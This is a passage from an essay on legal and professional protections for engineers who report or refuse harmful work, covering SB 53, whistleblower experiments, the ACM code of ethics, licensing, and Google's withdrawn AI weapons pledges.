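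The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let a worker complain to the Labor Department and sue if the department didn't act. It would also forbid contracts that waive these rights. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists independent contractors among the people the bill would protect. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill might not cover outside evaluators hired to test the most advanced models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap matters because the main American laws on catastrophic AI risk are state laws such as SB 53.

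### Speaking publicly

American whistleblower laws give little protection to an engineer who talks to a journalist. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers. SB 53 and Section 740 protect reports to managers and public bodies, but not to the press. She may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, or a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company.

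Refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement can be expensive. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign one that would last for life. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered him little protection. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

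Kokotajlo's case differs from the earlier examples of retaliation because he risked shares he had already earned, rather than the future pay an engineer risks by refusing a task. Few people can afford to give up that much to speak freely, and the public hears nothing from those who sign.

SB 53 would solve only part of this problem. It bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Kokotajlo wanted to be able to warn the public, but the permitted recipients don't include the public. A company could still ask a departing researcher not to criticise it in a newspaper.

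The EU directive protects an engineer who goes public if she has reported a breach to an authority and it hasn't acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Contracts can't waive this right. In Britain, too, a contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions. For example, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable.

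In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act jointly over pay or working conditions, with or without a union, but it excludes supervisors. It offers much less protection when the protest is about a product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television station technicians who were in a contract dispute handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes and didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissals because it considered the leaflets disloyal.

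Engineers who demand that their employer cancel a military contract could have the same difficulty. Their position would be stronger if they asked that nobody be punished for declining to work on it, because that demand concerns their own working conditions. The protesters whom Google and Microsoft fired over Israeli contracts had mostly demanded an end to the contracts, and their employers also accused them of disruption.

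### Three requests

Suppose the retailer wants to sell records of its customers' movements to a broker without telling them. California's privacy law requires larger companies to tell customers about such sales and let them opt out, so the engineer who writes the nightly copy can cite that law. Section 1102.5 protects her if she reports the plan with reasonable cause to think it illegal. She can also refuse to write the copy, but she may lose protection if a court later finds that the sale was legal. In New York, a reasonable belief that the plan was illegal would protect her whether she reported it or refused. Whistleblowing rules in the EU and Britain would protect her for reporting a breach of data protection law, but not for only refusing to take part. She can use any of these protections only if she knows what the copy is for.

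The three screens of offers are a harder case, partly because they may not be lawful. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. An engineer who doubts the page could ask which laws the lawyers have checked it against. If they have checked carefully and the page is legal, neither California statute protects her, and wasting customers' money doesn't count as a danger to health or safety under New York or British law. A German engineer could claim a conflict of conscience but would struggle to convince a judge that building the page caused one.

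Some lawful features threaten health. If Sourour had worked in New York under today's law and had known about the drug's side effects, he could have argued that a quiz steering teenage girls towards it was a specific danger to the public. An engineer with evidence from the company's own research might be able to argue the same about a feature that keeps depressed teenagers scrolling through posts about self-harm. She would have more trouble making that case against a feature that makes millions of users slightly more anxious, because the danger is neither specific nor easy to prove.

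Finally, suppose a tester at a large AI company in California finds that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and her managers plan to release it anyway. SB 53, which was written for cases like this, protects her if she discloses the danger, including to the attorney general, and the company can't enforce a contract that forbids it. But the statute doesn't cover refusing to help with the launch. To be protected for refusing, she would have to rely on Section 1102.5(c) and show that the release would break a law, such as the requirement that the company follow its own framework. A tester in New York could rely on Section 740 for both disclosing and refusing.

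Even SB 53 may not cover a more general fear, such as Jacob Coxon's fear that the race towards superintelligence endangers everyone. The danger has to be "specific and substantial", and a court might well decide that a whole industry's strategy is not specific enough. Alex Turner's objections to Google's Pentagon agreement would face another obstacle, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

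### Whether protection and rewards bring more reports

It is hard to tell how much these laws change behaviour. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) notes that whistleblowing is rare and that the people involved seldom want to discuss it with researchers. Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute, because the factors that predict an intention to report don't always predict reporting. The paper cites a 2005 review which found that people were more likely to report wrongdoing when it was serious and when their organisation's climate favoured reporting, but each of the review's findings rested on only two to six studies.

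Fischer and Gollwitzer describe an experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) in which people played a game for real money. A manager could break a "law" to earn more for everyone in the firm at the expense of players outside it, and employees decided whether they would report a manager who did this. It was a demanding test because reporting cost both the employee and the manager money and did nothing to repay the outsiders.

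Butler and colleagues found that a financial reward made reporting significantly more likely and didn't substantially weaken people's other motives. Expecting to be judged by the public encouraged reporting when outsiders could see the harm, and discouraged it when they couldn't. This could discourage engineers from reporting hidden harms such as covert tracking, because outsiders may see only the disloyalty.

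Rewards don't always encourage reporting, though. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical cases of illegal conduct and varied the legal incentives to report it. When the misconduct offended people's ethics strongly enough, money was sometimes unnecessary or even counterproductive, because a small reward can make reporting seem like a poorly paid transaction instead of an act of conscience.

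Evidence from real fraud cases suggests that large rewards make employees more likely to report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in American health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but the industry differs from others in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The rewards are also available only when the government has lost money, which it doesn't when a retailer sells customers' locations.

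Protection can attract false reports as well as true ones. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this with a game in which managers could commit fraud and employees could report it, truthfully or not. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could make a false claim to gain protection. When the rules protected anyone who claimed to believe that something was wrong, both true and false reports increased. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate each report, which weakened the deterrent against fraud. Requiring evidence of wrongdoing reduced these problems.

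More true reports could lead to less detection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a regulator can investigate 30 reports a year. Without protection, it receives 20 true reports and five false ones, investigates them all and finds 20 cases of wrongdoing. With protection, it receives 40 true reports and 40 false ones. If it can't tell them apart and picks 30 at random, it finds about 15 cases.

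A regulator can usually do better than pick at random, and engineers often have evidence, such as code or tickets, that makes a report easy to check. The experiment still points to a trade-off for lawmakers, because the stricter rule produces fewer false reports but leaves honestly mistaken engineers unprotected, as California's rule on refusal does. None of these experiments gave anyone a harmful task to refuse, so they don't show whether a right to refuse would lead more engineers to do so.

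### Employers' objections

Employers can reasonably worry that an employee who expects to be dismissed will make a complaint to protect herself. SB 53's burden of proof makes this worry more serious, because a company might keep a poor engineer rather than try to prove it had other reasons for dismissing her. But a temporary court order under SB 53 can't stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct, and a New York court can make an employee pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis.

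Trade secrets are another concern. An AI company could lose years of research if an employee sent its model's design to the wrong person. That risk is a good reason to send reports to a regulator that can keep them confidential, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. It is a much weaker reason to ban criticism for life, since a former researcher can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work.

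A company may also want the chance to fix a problem before an outsider hears of it. New York's statute generally requires an employee to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable opportunity to act. She can skip this step if, for example, danger is imminent or she reasonably believes the supervisor would destroy evidence. The ventilator engineer who took the backdated test report to the British regulator would have had a good claim to that exception.

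The hardest objection to protecting people who refuse lawful work they consider harmful is that one engineer could hold up a project that her colleagues, the company's lawyers and elected lawmakers all thought acceptable. The New Jersey court ruled against Grace Pierce for much the same reason, predicting chaos if a single researcher could decide whether a project went ahead.

But the law can protect an engineer's refusal without letting her stop the project. The company could still assign the work to a willing colleague, as it usually can when someone is ill. German courts protect objectors in this way, but they allow the employer to dismiss an objector if it has no other work for her. A similar American law would place very little burden on a company with hundreds of other projects. A small firm might have no other work to offer, so an engineer there might need severance pay or unemployment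 benefits instead.

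## Codes of ethics, training and company red lines

An engineer who objects to a lawful feature usually has no statute to cite, but she may be able to cite her profession's code of ethics or her employer's rules. The best-known code in software is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. The ACM revised it in 2018 for the first time since 1992.

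The code tells members to "avoid harm" and gives them an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If their leaders don't act, members may have to blow the whistle, but they should first assess carefully whether to do so, because misguided reports can do harm too. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision, said that programmers should ask themselves whether to "facilitate things that are bad for society", and that under the code they should not.

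The ACM has little power to enforce its code of ethics. Under the code, members should treat violations "as inconsistent with membership in the ACM", and the ACM accepts complaints about members who may have broken it. But an expelled member can still work as a programmer, and many programmers never joined.

### Testing the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code of ethics affects what developers say they would do. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

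All participants then considered 11 scenarios, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most scenarios came from questions programmers had posted online. Because people don't need a code of ethics to answer easy questions, the researchers favoured scenarios that had divided a small trial group.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals, even after the researchers excluded two students who seemed not to have read it. Two scenarios resembled real scandals, one at Volkswagen and one at Waymo, where an engineer took self-driving car code home.

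| Would do it | Students shown the code | Other students | Professionals shown the code | Other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy work data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The paper labels the answers to the first scenario only A and B. A must mean writing the software, because none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal chose to write it, and too many students chose B for all 19 to have avoided that answer.

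Forty percent of the professionals said they would write the test-evading software, while only about 10% said they would take data home. They may have been more careful with their employer's property than with the public's interests, though the data scenario also offered the easy alternative of staying late at the office.

The headline of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is stronger than the evidence supports. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Among professionals, its results were compatible with anything from a 13-percentage-point drop in the share willing to write the test-evading software to a 24-point rise. Both groups had also just read that ethics mattered at their company, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that reminder. It tested one brief reading of the code, with no manager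 pressing for an answer and no penalty for breaking the code. Developers who have discussed the code with colleagues for years might respond differently.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with other developers. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. One covered three Finnish healthcare startups, where staff sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to address them in their products.

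Research in other industries suggests that enforcing a company code improves conduct. *Effective, but not all the time*, a 2010 analysis that pooled earlier studies, found slightly worse conduct where a code existed, but better conduct where the company enforced one. Companies may adopt codes in response to a scandal, which could explain the first result. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that also pooled earlier studies, found by contrast that having a code helped, as did enforcement and support from senior managers. However, *Good apples in good barrels* warns that few studies support the conclusion about enforcement.

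*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010) also found that several influences predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions. This is another reason for caution in drawing conclusions from imagined choices like those in McNamara and colleagues' study.

### What ethics courses change

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of ethics courses on attitudes. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) reported that short ethics modules within computing courses at Northeastern University improved students' moral attitudes and left them feeling better prepared. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people scored higher on noticing ethical issues and thinking through consequences after a group discussion that included AI agents.

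These gains may fade. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes research in which first-year students became more interested in ethics and more confident about handling it after one module. Extra modules in the same semester didn't increase their confidence. Their scores fell between semesters and recovered only when they took another module.

Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident about raising ethical issues and more likely to believe that workplaces respond to concerns. Among 132 respondents who had noticed an ethical problem at work, those who held these attitudes more strongly were more likely to say they had acted on it.

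The links are weak, though. On a scale where 1 is a perfect link, the link between taking a course and confidence was 0.30, and the link between confidence and having acted was 0.16. Even if both were causal, the effect of a course on action through confidence would be only about 0.05 (0.30 × 0.16). The second link could also run the other way, because people who speak up successfully become more confident. The belief that workplaces respond may also be wrong. A graduate who trusts her employer to listen could be badly surprised, as the four carmaker developers were when their manager threatened their jobs.

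Those who took the course were also slightly more inclined to think that technology can solve any problem. This belief might lead an engineer to look for a safer design when she should ask whether to build the feature at all.

Most of the students in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* attended universities that taught computing ethics in some form, yet they ranked ethics last of six considerations in choosing a job, and pay first. One respondent would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness, a financial pressure that ethics teaching doesn't relieve. The study had no comparison group, so students without such teaching might have cared about ethics even less.

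Stories about real scandals may be a better way to teach ethics. In McNamara and colleagues' study, none of the students who mentioned the Volkswagen case were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with about 27% of those who didn't mention it. The students who mentioned it may already have cared more about ethics. A researcher could test this by telling the story to a randomly chosen half of a class, then asking the whole class about a different kind of deception, since students who have just heard about Volkswagen will easily spot another rigged emissions test.

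### Who knows the norms and who speaks up

Most people who build AI systems say they know the main ethical principles. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in AI-related roles in 43 countries, including 307 with AI development experience. Of those 307, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, and 76% with democracy and the rule of law, the least familiar principle. About 68% said they always or often considered such principles in their work. Around 60% knew any given set of official rules or standards, such as the EU's AI Act.

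People rated their own familiarity, so they may have exaggerated it. Still, ignorance of the principles is unlikely to be the main reason engineers comply. Managers were the most familiar with the principles. Testers and security staff are well placed to notice what a finished feature does, but they were among the least familiar with the principles other than privacy.

About 60% of the managers Baldwin and colleagues surveyed also said their company trained employees in AI ethics, and 52% said it regularly audited its systems. Asked who was responsible for following the principles, with more than one answer allowed, 64% named the development team and 64% named upper management, so engineers and executives could each assume the other group was responsible.

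In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, 68 of the 181 software practitioners who answered the question (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. A quarter of those who saw ethical issues in their company's software said they could rarely or never intervene. Of all 217 practitioners in the sample, 45% said their training as new staff had definitely covered ethics, and 14% said it definitely had not.

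Women were more likely than men to raise ethical issues with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that their views had influenced the product. But over half the respondents were either white men from richer countries or Black women from poorer ones, many of them in South Africa, so the survey can't separate the effects of gender, race and country. One explanation the researchers suggest is that South African companies consult their staff more widely, partly because of *ubuntu*, a philosophy of shared responsibility. If they are right, willingness to speak up depends partly on how a company makes decisions, which managers can change.

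Engineers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, 26% of students near or just past graduation had no concern about working for a company known to damage people's mental health, but 43% thought people in their field typically had none. A code of ethics could help even if engineers learned nothing new from it. If a team openly agreed to follow the code, an engineer would know, before she had to object alone, that at least some of her colleagues took harm seriously.

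### Doctors, civil engineers and licences

Civil engineers can have stronger backing for a refusal. In the United States, plans for a large building generally need a licensed engineer's seal. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells members to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property. State boards can also take away a licence. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

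A licence makes compliance risky too. Suppose the junior engineer from the earlier example needed a licence worth $500,000 in future earnings, and building a dangerous feature carried a 10% chance of losing it. Complying would then cost her an expected $50,000, compared with $40,000 for refusing. Her manager would also find it harder to replace her, because any other licensed engineer would face the same risk. A licence has these effects only if the licensing board treats building the feature as misconduct and the law requires a licensed engineer to approve it. Many American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence.

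Doctors and nurses in many countries have a right to refuse certain lawful work on grounds of conscience. Britain's Abortion Act lets staff decline to take part in abortions except in emergencies. American federal law gives similar protection to staff at many institutions that receive federal money.

Italy offers some evidence that such a right makes refusal easier. Roughly two thirds of its gynaecologists have registered as objectors to abortion. Their beliefs explain part of this, but some may object to avoid extra work or damage to their careers. Still, the figure suggests that refusal can become normal when the law protects it and many colleagues do it. Patients may have to travel to find a willing doctor, but users would seldom suffer in a similar way if an engineer declined to build a tracker.

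The right to conscientious objection can be narrow. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court ruled against two senior midwives in Glasgow who didn't want to supervise staff involved in abortions, because the law protected only refusals to take part hands-on. A similar rule for software would have to specify whether the engineer who copies the retailer's database takes part in the tracking.

Professional norms can stop a practice when the law requires professionals who are hard to replace. In February 2006, California needed anaesthesiologists to attend the execution of Michael Morales after a judge questioned whether the state's method would cause pain. Medical associations opposed doctors' participation in executions, but two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend. They withdrew when they learned that they might have to intervene, and the state postponed the execution. California hasn't executed anyone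 since, though later court cases and a governor's moratorium contributed heavily to that. The doctors' refusal would have changed little if the state could have used any prison employee instead.

### The case against licensing programmers

In 1999 the ACM opposed licensing software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. American engineering boards later offered a licensing exam in software engineering, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Most employers didn't require the exam, so few programmers had any reason to take it.

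A compulsory licence would shut out some capable self-taught programmers, and companies could send work to countries that didn't require one. A licensing board would also need to agree on what every programmer should know, although writing games takes different knowledge from writing ventilator software, and the tools might change before the board reached agreement.

Licensing also works much better for some harms than for others. A board could discipline an engineer who ignored a ventilator's failed tests, because experts can agree on what a safe ventilator does. It would struggle to decide whether three screens of offers are misconduct or ordinary marketing. If it ruled on military work, it would take sides in a political dispute among its members.

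A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. The law could let anyone write software whose failure could kill people, but require a licensed engineer to approve it. This would work even if a coding agent wrote all the code, since the licence would apply to the person who approved it, but it would not cover the retailer's tracker.

### Why precise rules help

Broad principles are a poor basis for a refusal, even for a licensed professional. When Grace Pierce refused to work on the diarrhoea medicine, the New Jersey court accepted that a profession's code could sometimes express public policy, but it didn't think the Hippocratic oath was specific enough to forbid her research.

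In *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015) found across five studies that people made more ethical decisions under specific rules than under general ones. They think this is because breaking a specific rule is harder to rationalise, and they ruled out fear of punishment as the explanation. This fits the experiments in which people seemed less swayed by the replacement argument when a clear norm condemned an act.

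If the retailer's policy was "we respect our customers' privacy", the manager could answer an objection by saying that a shorter privacy notice is easier to read and that the broker has promised to keep the data safe. If the policy was "we never send location data to a company that our privacy notice doesn't name", the engineer would only have to ask for the partner's name and check the notice, without persuading anyone that tracking is wrong. The manager would then have to stop, change the notice or ask someone senior for an exception, any of which would make the tracker harder to keep secret.

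A precise rule still has gaps. The manager could send the broker a list of the shops each customer had visited and argue that this wasn't location data. People may also assume that anything the rules don't forbid is acceptable. A company can reduce both problems by briefly stating the rule's purpose and naming someone independent of the project to settle doubtful cases.

### Google's deleted prohibitions

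Google wrote fairly specific rules after the Maven protest in 2018. Its AI principles included a list of four "Applications we will not pursue", according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* quotes the rule on weapons, which covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury.

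That rule would have helped an engineer whose manager asked her to write targeting software for a missile. It was much less useful to someone who maintained cloud services that an army also used, because the main purpose of those services wasn't to injure anyone. The Verge reported that some employees thought Google's military contracts violated the principles. Google kept the Israeli cloud contract, and no outside body could decide whose reading of the rule was correct.

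On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the replacement, which promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the new language vague. A letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025) asked Google why it had dropped the limits and whether it was developing any AI products that could count as weapons.

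Google's revised AI principles may still prevent some harmful work, since a reviewer could decide that a project lacks proper oversight. But they changed how an engineer could object. In January 2025, she could have told her manager that a weapons project broke company policy. A month later, she would have had to argue that its oversight was inadequate or admit that the objection was her own. Google (2026) still describes its work as guided by its AI principles, and the company signed the Pentagon agreement under the revised version.

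Google's AI staff had heard such a promise before. According to The Verge, Demis Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google kept its technology out of military and surveillance work. Someone who joined because of either promise had no obvious way to enforce it.

Companies do need to be able to change their rules. A ban written in 2018 may fit badly after a war or a new kind of attack, and executives who can never revise a red line may decide not to draw one. But a company could make changes slower and more open by requiring a board vote, publishing its reasons and giving staff several months' notice. The notice would at least give an engineer who had relied on the old rule time to organise with colleagues or look for another job before her manager assigned her weapons work. The company could also write a right to decline weapons work into employment contracts, so that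 removing the public ban wouldn't automatically remove the right.
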